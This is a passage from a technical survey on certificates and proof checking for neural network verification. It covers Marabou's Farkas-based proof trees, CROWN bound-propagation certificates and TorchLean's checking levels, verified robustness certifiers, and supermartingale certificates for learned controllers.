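$$h_1 - x - a_1 = 0, \qquad h_2 - x - a_2 = 0, \qquad h_1 - h_2 - o = 0,$$

and the supposed counterexample sets the lower limit of $o$ to 1/4. Each leaf of a Marabou proof stores a vector $w$ with one multiplier per equation, which may be negative because the constraints are equations. The checker multiplies the equations by $w$ and adds them, which gives an expression that must equal 0. It then works out the largest value that the limits allow, using the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one. If even this value is below 0, the branch contains no counterexample.

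For the branch $x \le 0$, the vector $(0, 0, 1)$ gives $h_1 - h_2 - o$. Since $h_1 \le 0$, $h_2 \ge 0$ and $o \ge 1/4$, this is at most $-1/4$. For the branch $x \ge 0$, the vector $(-1, 1, 1)$ gives $a_1 - a_2 - o$, which is also at most $-1/4$ because $a_1 = 0$ there.

This format doesn't need to store multipliers for the limits, because the checker computes them from $w$. It also tolerates some rounding. If the vector for $x \ge 0$ began with −0.999 instead of −1, $x$ and $h_1$ would no longer cancel completely. But both have limits, so the checker would find a largest value of −0.249, which still proves the contradiction. A checker that requires $y^{\mathsf T}A$ to be exactly 0 would reject a certificate with a similar error, so the certificate's producer has to make rounded multipliers exact first.

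Marabou obtains $w$ with little extra computation. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly combines equations in search of a solution. When it produces an equation that no values within the limits can satisfy, the multipliers used to form that equation are the entries of $w$. In the 2022 tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

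To reduce the number of splits, Marabou also deduces tighter limits from the ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. This step depends on how a ReLU works, so adding equations can't justify it. The proof therefore includes a *lemma*, which consists of a vector proving that the output is at most 5 and a rule for applying that limit to the input. Later leaves and lemmas can use the new limit.

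### The proved checker and its cost

Marabou's own checker for these trees computes in floating point. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, give the soundness theorem for the Imandra version. Let $A$ be the matrix of equations, $l$ and $u$ the limits, $C$ the list of ReLU constraints and $T$ a proof tree. The theorem is

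$$\mathrm{check}(A, u, l, C, T) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no } s \text{ satisfies } As = 0,\; l \le s \le u \text{ and } C.$$

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the easy direction of the Farkas lemma is enough, and proving it with its supporting lemmas took almost 200 lines. At a split, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution of the parent problem also satisfies the tightened limits of at least one child. This is true for a ReLU split only if the three variables involved belong to a ReLU, so the checker looks each one up in $C$. Without this check, a solver could produce a false proof by picking unrelated variables and assuming they are zero whenever that helped.

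Imandra computes with real numbers exactly, so rounding can't affect the result. Desmartin and colleagues measured the average time per query on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and on a set of robot navigation controllers.

| | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
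| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| The Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The reported slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times is the Imandra checking time divided by Marabou's solving time. The Imandra checker is roughly 8,000 times slower than Marabou's own checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. A user has to solve the query before checking the proof, and the two steps together take about 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone.

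Desmartin and colleagues suspect that most of the difference comes from exact arithmetic and from lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. Verified programs outside Imandra also check Farkas steps. Philipp added certificates to z3 that justify linear arithmetic with one fraction per inequality, and both of that project's verified checkers accept them.

The tests were also easier than they look. Marabou produced 293 and 213 proofs for the two benchmarks, but the comparison left out those of 5 MB or more. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off the lemmas about ReLUs. Their checker has code for these lemmas, but they haven't yet proved it sound. The theorem therefore covers the structure of Marabou's proofs but not the lemmas, which they describe as key to handling larger problems.

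The theorem also takes the equations as given, so the checker, like `certify`, can't detect a mistake in how another program set up the problem. Desmartin and colleagues plan to fix this by connecting the checker to a specification language such as Vehicle through a verified translation.

### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it can be determined whether they will be useful. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the useless ones. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the program identifies the limits that the leaf's vector uses and the lemmas that supplied them. It then does the same for those lemmas, and so on. Once Marabou has finished with a part of the tree, the program can delete any lemma from that part that no proof used.

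A second step removes lemmas that a leaf's proof doesn't need because its contradiction is stronger than necessary. In one example, the largest value at a leaf is −2, and the calculation uses a lemma that lowers a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. With the original limit, the largest value is −1, which is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma. The program first tries to remove the lemmas that contribute least, to drop as many as possible from each vector. If it removed too much, the contradiction would disappear and the checker would reject the proof.

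The table gives averages with both steps, over the queries that every version of the program solved. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size, before and after | Checking time, before and after | Solving time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 s → 7.8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| Certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s | 87 s → 93 s |
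| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |
| Types of wine | 55,343 → 34,852 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | 61 s → 60 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | 0.55 s → 0.58 s |
| Short texts | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |

Isac and colleagues give slightly different main figures for the version they consider best, which first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others. They report that it made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but increased solving time by 7% to 20%.

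The program can't remove leaves, so unnecessary lemmas must have made up more than four-fifths of the average collision-avoidance proof. On the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, even with Marabou's fast checker.

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 GB of memory, it ran out on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries. With only the first step of the method, it never ran out, and the number of queries it proved to have no counterexample rose from 82 to 107. Another 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. Adding the second step made the results slightly worse, with 104 queries proved and 11 out of memory.

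All these checking times are for Marabou's own checker. The Imandra theorem doesn't cover lemmas, so a builder currently has to choose between the proved checker and the proofs that scale best. Isac and colleagues plan to extend the proved checker.

### Proving a smaller network instead

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a different way to get small proofs, by running Marabou on a smaller network. The tool CORA finds neurons whose values lie in similar ranges, removes them, and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer. The smaller network therefore produces a set of possible outputs for each input. If this set always contains the original network's output, a proof that the smaller network meets the specification also applies to the original.

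The complete proof has a part for each of these claims. Marabou can already prove that the smaller network meets the specification, once the added ranges are written as pairs of inequalities. Elboher and colleagues give rules for proving that the smaller network covers the original by following the removals layer by layer. If Marabou finds a counterexample that doesn't hold for the original network, CORA restores some detail and the process starts again. Marabou produces a proof only after finding that the smaller network meets the specification, so it doesn't waste time on proofs for failed attempts.

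An error in the paper's worked example shows why the coverage claim needs its own proof. CORA removes three hidden neurons, whose combined effect on the output lies between −0.55 and −0.45. But the inequalities written out for Marabou use −0.05 to 0.45, the range given for the output itself. The two remaining neurons contribute at least 0.3, so under these inequalities the smaller network always outputs at least 0.25, while the original network outputs 0.2 for one allowed input. Marabou could easily prove that this smaller network meets the specification, which forbids negative outputs, but the proof wouldn't apply to the original. A checker that recomputed the effect of the removed neurons would catch the error.

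Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't yet implemented or tested it. The saving is plausible, since smaller networks should have smaller proofs. But wide ranges can create false counterexamples, and each round of added detail makes the network larger again.

### What still limits scale

The main obstacle is the number of leaves, which can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each leaf needs only a short vector, and Gokavarapu's limit guarantees that a contradiction never needs many multipliers, but compressing the proof within each leaf doesn't reduce the number of leaves.

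Farkas certificates can reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check, because a zero multiplier shows that the contradiction doesn't use that constraint directly. Suppose a verifier has split on several units before it reaches a contradiction, and the constraints from ten of those splits all have a multiplier of zero. If the contradiction also doesn't use any limits deduced from those ten splits, it holds for all 1,024 combinations of the ten units, and the verifier can skip the rest. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) turns this idea into a proof rule but only outlines experiments. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) implements a verifier that learns from its proofs in this way. It writes them in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so its users don't depend on a checker made for one verifier.

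In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer also wanted a proof format that different verifiers could share. Their format records the tree of choices between active and inactive ReLUs, which many verifiers explore in some form. They proved their checking algorithm correct, and their checker was significantly faster than earlier ones on 400 problems involving 16 networks.

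The need for linear constraints also limits which networks these proofs can cover. ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum of several values, become linear after enough splits. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid don't, so a verifier has to approximate them, and Marabou doesn't produce proofs for these approximations.

Even for ReLU networks, the practical limits are low. The handwritten-digit benchmark used a network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, far smaller than modern image models. Marabou with proofs reached the five-hour limit on 81 of the benchmark's 189 queries, and minimisation reduced this only to 67. Isac and colleagues say they included every competition benchmark on which Marabou with proofs reasonably scales.

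Marabou was not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on bound propagation, run on graphics processors. This method computes ranges layer by layer and splits only when those ranges are too wide. Isac and colleagues hope to support such methods, but each step that replaces a nonlinear function with linear bounds would also need a proof.

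## Bound-propagation certificates and how much of them is checked

Proving that a pair of linear bounds on a ReLU is valid takes a few lines of algebra. A certificate from a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can contain thousands of these bounds, and what it guarantees depends on how much of it the checker recomputes.

Interval bounds give each value in a network a lower and an upper limit but don't track how the values vary together, so `certify` couldn't prove that a score of $x$ is higher than a score of $x - 0.1$. CROWN, the family of methods that includes α,β-CROWN, instead bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the network's input. When it subtracts one score from the other, the $x$ cancels and leaves 0.1.

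### One neuron

Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $y = x - 0.5$ and $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. Intervals give $y$ a range of −0.5 to 0.5 and $z$ a range of 0 to 0.5. CROWN's upper line is the sloping side of the triangle that a linear solver would use. It joins $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$:

$$z \le \tfrac12\,(y + 0.5) = \tfrac12 x.$$

Suppose a specification needs a lower bound on $x - z$. Intervals give a bound of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The upper line gives $x - z \ge x - \tfrac12 x = \tfrac12 x \ge 0$, and 0 is the true minimum.

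For the lower line there is a choice. Both $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge y$ are true, so any weighted average of them is true as well:

$$z \ge \alpha y \quad\text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The best slope depends on what the verifier is trying to bound. The table shows the lower bounds that three slopes give.

| Quantity | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1/2$ | $\alpha = 1$ | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
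| $z$ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $z - x/2$ | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| $z - x$ | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that searches for good slopes, adjusts the slope of each neuron by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the result looser.

The slope is also a Farkas multiplier. Multiplying $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge y$ by 1/2 each and adding them gives $z \ge y/2 = x/2 - 0.25$, which is the best bound in the middle row. CROWN therefore finds the same kind of proof as a linear solver does, without running one.

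If the lines aren't tight enough, the verifier can split the range at $x = 0.5$, so that $z$ is exactly 0 on the left half and exactly $y$ on the right. In a large network, one split leaves many neurons undecided, so the verifier may have to keep splitting. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can divide an input region into tens of thousands of pieces and bound them in parallel on a graphics processor.

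For a network with several layers, CROWN usually starts from the quantity of interest, such as a margin, and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until the expression contains only the inputs. The minimum over a box then follows from the limits of each input, much as Marabou's checker finds the largest value at a leaf. With different lines, the same method works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid as well as for piecewise-linear networks.

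### What the certificate stores, and how a checker replays it

A node certificate in TorchLean's format records up to four things for each operation in the network:

- an interval for each value;
- a lower and an upper linear function of the input;
- the slopes $\alpha$, for ReLUs;
- the phases $\beta$, where −1 marks a ReLU as inactive, 1 as active and 0 as undecided.

For the neuron above, the entry might give $y$ the interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$, with $\alpha = 1/2$, $\beta = 0$, the upper line $x/2$ and the lower line $x/2 - 0.25$. TorchLean describes a checker that goes through the nodes in order and does the following at each one:

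1. It confirms that the dimensions fit and reads the bounds of the earlier nodes that feed into this one.
2. It compares the phase with the interval. If the file says $\beta = 1$, the checker rejects it, because $y$ can be as low as −0.5. On the branch from 0.5 to 1, it would accept the same phase.
3. It recomputes the two lines from the earlier bounds, the network's weights and the stored slope.
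4. It compares the result with the lines in the file and rejects the file if they disagree.

After the last node, the checker confirms that the output bounds imply the property. It doesn't need to search for slopes or choose where to split.

The comparison in step 4 allows a small tolerance because the file stores decimals. This can let an error into later steps if the checker continues with the file's number instead of its own. For example, the bound $z \le x/2 - 0.000001$ is false at $x = 0$, where $z$ is 0, but it is within 0.00001 of the correct line. Weights in later layers can amplify the error. George and colleagues sketch a safer rule for intervals that allows the file's limits to be looser than the recomputed ones but never tighter.

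### Three levels of checking

TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* separates three levels of confidence. The neuron shows what can still go wrong at each.

| Level | What the checker or theorem establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check | The file is consistent, and its stated bounds are good enough for the claim | The bounds themselves. A file could state that $z \le 0.4$, although $z$ reaches 0.5. |
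| Recompute and compare | Lean's own rule produces the same bounds | The rule. If the solver and the checker both used $z \le y/2$, they would agree on a limit of 0.25. |
| Full soundness | A theorem shows that the rule's bounds contain every value the network can take | The link to the deployed network, including its weights, preprocessing and arithmetic |

The pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared shows why the second and third levels differ. A checker built on the same library would have recomputed the same wrong bounds and accepted them, whereas anyone trying to prove the rule sound for those layers would have been unable to complete the proof.

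TorchLean has theorems for the third level, and its *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)* explains how they work. For each operation, a lemma shows that if the bounds on its inputs are correct, so are the bounds on its output. Induction over the network's operations then extends this to the whole network. The proofs typically treat the network as a function on real numbers. The theorem for intervals covers addition, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU and a few smooth functions, but not convolution or softmax. TorchLean can compute bounds for some operations that the theorem doesn't cover. According to its documentation, users should not present those bounds as proved, and some of TorchLean's bounds for smooth functions are heuristics that may not contain the true value.

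### Leaves that don't cover the region

TorchLean's first format for importing results from α,β-CROWN, documented in May 2026, reaches only the first level. When α,β-CROWN splits a region, the final pieces are called *leaves*. The file lists an outer box and, for each leaf, a box, some lower bounds and the thresholds those bounds must exceed. It contains neither the network nor a hash of it, so the file doesn't link the numbers to a particular set of weights.

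According to TorchLean's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate*, the checker tests whether each leaf lies inside the outer box and whether at least one of the leaf's lower bounds exceeds its threshold. One is enough because a counterexample would have to violate every threshold condition at once. The checker doesn't recompute the bounds, and TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows* says that the certificate files don't yet carry a checkable proof of them.

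There is a second weakness, which has nothing to do with how the solver computes its bounds. Suppose someone claims that $z - x/2$ stays above −0.2 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The claim is false, because the value falls to −0.25 at $x = 0.5$. Now suppose a faulty run exports only the leaves $[0, 0.3]$ and $[0.7, 1]$:

| Leaf | Value of $z - x/2$ | Lower bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 0.3]$ | $-x/2$ | −0.15 | −0.2 |
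| $[0.7, 1]$ | $x/2 - 0.5$ | −0.15 | −0.2 |

Both leaves pass. The exporter derives the outer box from the smallest and largest limits among the leaves, so the box is $[0, 1]$ and contains both leaves. The checker accepts the file, even though every $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6 violates the claim.

Recomputing the bounds wouldn't reveal this, because both bounds are correct. The documented tests don't establish that the leaves cover the region. The nesting test always passes on an undamaged file from this exporter, because the exporter draws the outer box around the leaves. If the run had also lost the leaf $[0.7, 1]$, the outer box would have shrunk to $[0, 0.3]$ and the file would still have passed.

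To close the gap, the checker has to take the region from the specification, not from the leaves, and then needs evidence that the leaves cover it. It could confirm that the leaves don't overlap and that their volumes add up exactly to the volume of the region. In this example, the lengths add up to 0.6 instead of 1. A simpler method is to store the splits, as Marabou's proof trees do. If every split cuts a box at a stated value of one input and the file accounts for both halves, the leaves cover the region by construction.

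Later versions probably have not fixed this. George and colleagues write that the checker for split regions validates coverage, but they are describing a general design, and the documentation of the actual format and checker mentions no such test. TorchLean's overview from July 2026 says that Lean checks the stated condition and records any remaining assumptions about the producer. Another version of the overview describes the certificate checks only in general terms. Neither mentions a new leaf format or a coverage test. Until either appears, a recipient of such a file should check coverage separately.

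### What TorchLean certified

George and colleagues tested the library on 30 properties of fully connected networks for handwritten digits, in the format of the verification competition. A Python script converted each network and property into a file. Lean then computed bounds on the network's outputs and reported either that no counterexample could exist or that the result was inconclusive. They also ran α-CROWN outside Lean on the same properties, without checking its results.

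| Method | Checked in Lean? | Properties certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN, working back from the property | Yes | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Yes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN on a CPU | No | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN on a graphics processor | No | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Checking in Lean currently certifies less than half of the properties that the unchecked tool does. Importing better slopes made the Lean run faster but did not certify any more properties. George and colleagues suspect that certifying the remaining properties would take tighter bounds inside the network, or splitting, and a producer would have to export that information too. The comparison covers only 30 properties, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

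The second experiment's results look better, but verification was much easier because the classifier is linear. It has no ReLUs to approximate, and a short formula gives the exact worst-case margin. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images of 8 × 8 digits right, and a Lean checker certified 318 of the 360 when each input value could change by up to 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The experiment shows that the path from an exported file to a Lean check works, but it doesn't test CROWN.

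It is also unclear which level of checking the 318 received. George and colleagues say that the checker replays the exported bounds and then tests the margin. But the tool described in TorchLean's *VerifyMarginCert* doesn't rerun bound propagation and only confirms that the stated lower bound for the correct class exceeds the stated upper bounds for the others. If that tool produced the figure, a faulty exporter could have inflated it.

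In the third experiment, a search looked for states in which a neural controller might violate a stability condition. The timings mentioned earlier (a fraction of a second in PyTorch and about 20 minutes in TorchLean's software model of float32) are for one round of this search, with ten candidate points and one gradient step. They measure the time taken to simulate every rounded operation, not the time taken to check a certificate. Nine of the ten candidates had a positive loss in PyTorch, compared with seven in TorchLean. Separately, TorchLean computed an upper bound of about 0.1869 on the loss over a small box of inputs.

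### What "Lean-verified" means here

George and colleagues call the first three rows of the digit results "Lean-verified". For these rows, a compiled Lean program did the arithmetic and reported success. The replay used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel can't check, so the kernel never confirmed that the checker accepted anything. The label therefore doesn't mean that the kernel accepted a proof of each property.

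The soundness theorems don't automatically apply to the program either, because they assume exact real arithmetic and the program rounds. Programs ordinarily round to the nearest representable number, which can raise a lower bound. For example, adding the 64-bit floating-point versions of 0.1 and 0.2 gives a result about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ above their exact sum, so the result is not a valid lower bound on that sum. An error this small rarely matters, but the theorems assume there is none.

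It is also not certain which theorem would apply to the six successes. George and colleagues describe the interval method as proved sound, but it certified none of the 30 properties. TorchLean's documentation lists further theorems for CROWN's rules at each node, while the six successes came from the pass that works backwards from the property. These six are still better supported than α-CROWN's thirteen because a separate program recomputed the bounds, but they are accepted checks, not Lean theorems about the networks.

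Better arithmetic would remove part of the problem. TorchLean has interval operations for its float32 model that round lower limits down and upper limits up, with proofs that the results contain the exact values. Another verifier, alabsystems' early-stage *ny*, released in 2026, avoids rounding in its final bounds by finding CROWN bounds in floating point and then deriving them again in exact fractions. It writes the result as a list of linear facts and Farkas multipliers, which a separate proof checker can replay.

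One of its examples is a network that computes $|x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the claim is that the output stays below 2. If the network computes $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the upper linear bounds on the two terms are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. These add up to 1, so the output is at most 1 and the claim holds. The exact certificates are available only for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, and ny switches them off in its competition mode to solve more problems. A recipient also has to check that the listed facts describe the right network.

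LeanCert, whose checkers also handle interval bounds for neural networks, can export some of its results as complete Lean projects. A recipient can rebuild the proof with their own copy of the kernel.

### Certifiers whose code or method has a proof

A simpler certification method makes it realistic to verify the whole program. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this with a method that needs only one number for each pair of classes, the same limit $L$ on how fast the margin can change that Murray's method uses. If the margin exceeds $L\varepsilon$ for every competing class, every input within a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ gets the same answer.

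To obtain $L$, the certifier first bounds how much each layer's matrix can stretch a distance. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of the bounds for all layers except the last limits the total stretching before the last layer. The certifier then multiplies this product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix to get $L$.

The earlier two-input network, with scores $2h_1$ and $h_2 + 0.4$, shows how conservative this method is. Its first matrix stretches distances by a factor of at most 2, and the difference between the last rows is $(2, -1)$, with length $\sqrt5$, so $L = 2\sqrt5 \approx 4.47$. At the centre of the box, $(0.9, 0.2)$, the margin is 1, which certifies every input within $1/4.47 \approx 0.22$. The nearest input where the class changes is about 0.35 away. The bound is loose, but the certifier computes $L$ only once and can then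 check each new output with a subtraction and a comparison.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against its specification. The specification requires that if the certifier returns "Certified" for an output, every input that produces this output is robust. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding error.

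Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. The first appeared when a layer had very small weights. They took an ordinary digit classifier, repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer, and doubled those of the last layer to compensate. The old certifier then computed far too small a value of $L$ and reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. Second, the certifier certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any distance. Third, rounding could reduce $L$ to zero.

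The old certifier also had a weakness in its design because it used power iteration to estimate how much a matrix stretches distances. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so it can stop at an estimate that is too low. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above.

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray later exploited this assumption with large cancelling biases. Murray also found counterexamples for the unmodified networks, but only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. The table compares what a proof covers in each of these systems.

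| System | What has a proof | How the network computes in the proof | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues | The certifier's code | Exactly | Dafny and its compiler, and that rounding in the network does no harm |
| Murray | The method, in Rocq | In standard floating point | An unverified Python program, and some assumed facts about matrix norms |
| TorchLean's node replay | The rules for supported operations | On real numbers | The compiled check and its rounding, and the exported network |
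| TorchLean's leaf check | Nothing about the network | Not applicable | The solver's bounds, the choice of network and the coverage |
| ny, where it emits certificates | Each result, by exact multipliers | Exactly | The proof checker, the listed facts, and that rounding in the network does no harm |

Rounding seems harder to account for with linear bounds than with Murray's method. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does and allows for floating-point error. At float32, the unmodified GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image networks because its allowances for rounding used up the margins. Murray's certifier did better on four of the five and was more than ten times faster. None of the systems in the table yet combines a proof about the floating-point network with a proof of the code that certifies it.

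## Learned certificates and statistical guarantees

A bound on a controller's output covers a single decision, but a robot makes thousands in a row, and wind or sensor noise affects the outcome of each one. To prove that the robot stays safe without following every possible sequence of disturbances, control theorists use a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. If $V$ satisfies a few inequalities, a theorem gives a guarantee about the system's future, and $V$ serves as the certificate. Researchers increasingly train a neural network to find $V$.

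### From energy to expected value

For systems without randomness, the classical certificate is a *Lyapunov function*. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For example, a pendulum with friction keeps losing energy, so we can conclude that it eventually comes to rest without solving its equations of motion.

When there are random disturbances, a gust can raise $V$ under even the best controller, so the condition has to be about averages. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its current value. Suppose $V$ satisfies four conditions, where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$:

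- $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state;
- $V(x) \le 1$ for every starting state;
- $V(x) \ge 20$ for every unsafe state;
- $\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x)$ for every state.

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. To see why, follow the value of $V$ over time and freeze it when it first reaches 20. Call the result $M_t$. Freezing can't make the average rise, so $\mathbb{E}[M_t] \le 1$. Let $q_t$ be the chance that $V$ has reached 20 by time $t$. In those cases $M_t$ is at least 20, and otherwise it is at least 0, so

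$$20\,q_t \le \mathbb{E}[M_t] \le 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q_t \le \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so it holds however long the system runs. The result is called Ville's inequality. It also implies that a gambler who starts with 1 euro, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros.

A robot that never moves can satisfy these conditions. To prove that the robot also reaches a target, *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) requires $V$ to fall on average by at least a fixed $\epsilon > 0$ per step wherever the robot is outside the target and $V$ is below the unsafe level. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, the robot stays in this region for at most $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. With an unsafe level of $1/(1-\rho)$,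 it reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least $\rho$. A level of 20 corresponds to $\rho = 0.95$.

### The learner and the verifier

Checking a given $V$ is much easier than finding one. Zikelic (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, describes a loop that divides the work between two programs:

1. The learner trains a network $V$ on sampled states. The loss measures how far $V$ is above 1 at starting states, how far it is below 20 at unsafe ones, and how far it misses the required average decrease.
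2. The verifier divides the whole region of states into cells and tries to prove the inequalities on every cell.
3. If some cells fail, the verifier sends their centres back as new training points. It also subdivides cells where the failure may be due only to loose bounds.
4. The loop ends when every cell passes. If time runs out first, it returns nothing.

The learner is an untrusted producer, and even a training loss of zero does not prove that $V$ is a valid certificate. The loss covers only the sampled states, and $V$ might dip to 2 between two unsafe samples where it is above 20. $V$ would then bound the risk by 1/2 instead of 1/20. The learner also estimates the average decrease in $V$ from a few sampled disturbances. A gust that occurs with probability 1 in 1,000 and raises $V$ from 1 to 1,000 adds about 1 to the expected value, but a sample of 16 disturbances will usually miss it.

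The verifier can use interval bounds to check the limits on $V$ at starting and unsafe states. For the average decrease, Badings and colleagues test the centre $\tilde{x}$ of each cell against a stricter condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\tilde{x}')] < V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde{x}) - \tau K.$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde{x})$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the cell, $\tau$ measures the cell's size, and $K$ bounds how fast the expected next value can change between states. The extra $\tau K$ accounts for every other state in the cell. If $K = 50$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the expected next value must be more than 0.5 below the lower bound. The verifier also replaces the expectation with an upper bound, which it computes by dividing the possible disturbances into cells.

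Verification takes more computation when the required probability is high. For $\rho = 99.9999\%$, $V$ has to rise from 1 at the starting states to 1,000,000 at the unsafe ones, which makes $K$ huge and the cells tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. This makes the condition on the average decrease harder to meet, but they still verified specifications with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

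*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends the method to systems that move continuously instead of in steps. In one test, an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and random disturbances had to reach a target region, stay there and avoid unsafe states. Over five random seeds, training needed 3.2 rounds of verification on average, and each round took 14.9 seconds. A second system, a random process common in finance, needed 11.2 rounds of 21.1 seconds. Both systems have only two state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so these times can't be used to estimate how long a robot with a dozen joints would take.

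Their program returns a yes-or-no verdict, and the theorem behind it is proved on paper. The published rule for choosing which cells to test also has a gap. If the unsafe level is 20, $V$ must decrease on average at every state outside the target where $V$ is below 20. As printed, the rule tests only cells where the upper bound on $V$ is at most 20, so it would skip a cell where $V$ ranges from 15 to 25, although part of that cell needs the test. Badings and colleagues avoid this problem by including every cell where the lower bound on $V$ is below the unsafe level. The released code may do the same, but anyone who relies on it should check.

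### The function and the process

In a June 2026 talk, *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) argued that calling $V$ itself a supermartingale confuses a function with a random process. $V$ assigns one value to each state. The proof is about the value of $V$ as the system moves, and that process need not be a supermartingale even when $V$ satisfies every inequality.

A system with three states shows how this can happen. Let $V$ be 1 at the start, 0 at the target and 20 at an unsafe state. The system always moves from the start to the target and then to the unsafe state. The conditions for reaching a target hold, because they don't require $V$ to fall once the system is there. But the system is certain to become unsafe, with $V$ rising from 0 to 20. The theorem guarantees only that the system reaches the target before the unsafe state.

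The main fix is to stop the process when the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches the unsafe level, whichever comes first. The stopped process is a supermartingale, and the guarantee applies only until it stops. Guaranteeing what happens afterwards requires more conditions, such as those Neustroev and colleagues use to show that the pendulum stays in its target.

Neustroev describes two further repairs, and both can weaken the bound on the risk. If $V$ can be as low as −5, adding 5 everywhere makes it non-negative again. It then starts at 6 or less and is at least 25 on unsafe states, so the bound rises from 5% to 6/25, or 24%, just as a gambler who can borrow 5 euros has a better chance of reaching 20. If $V$ can rise slightly on average, subtracting a quantity that grows with time can compensate. For a rise of up to 0.001 per step, the bound becomes 10% over 1,000 steps and keeps growing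 with the number of steps.

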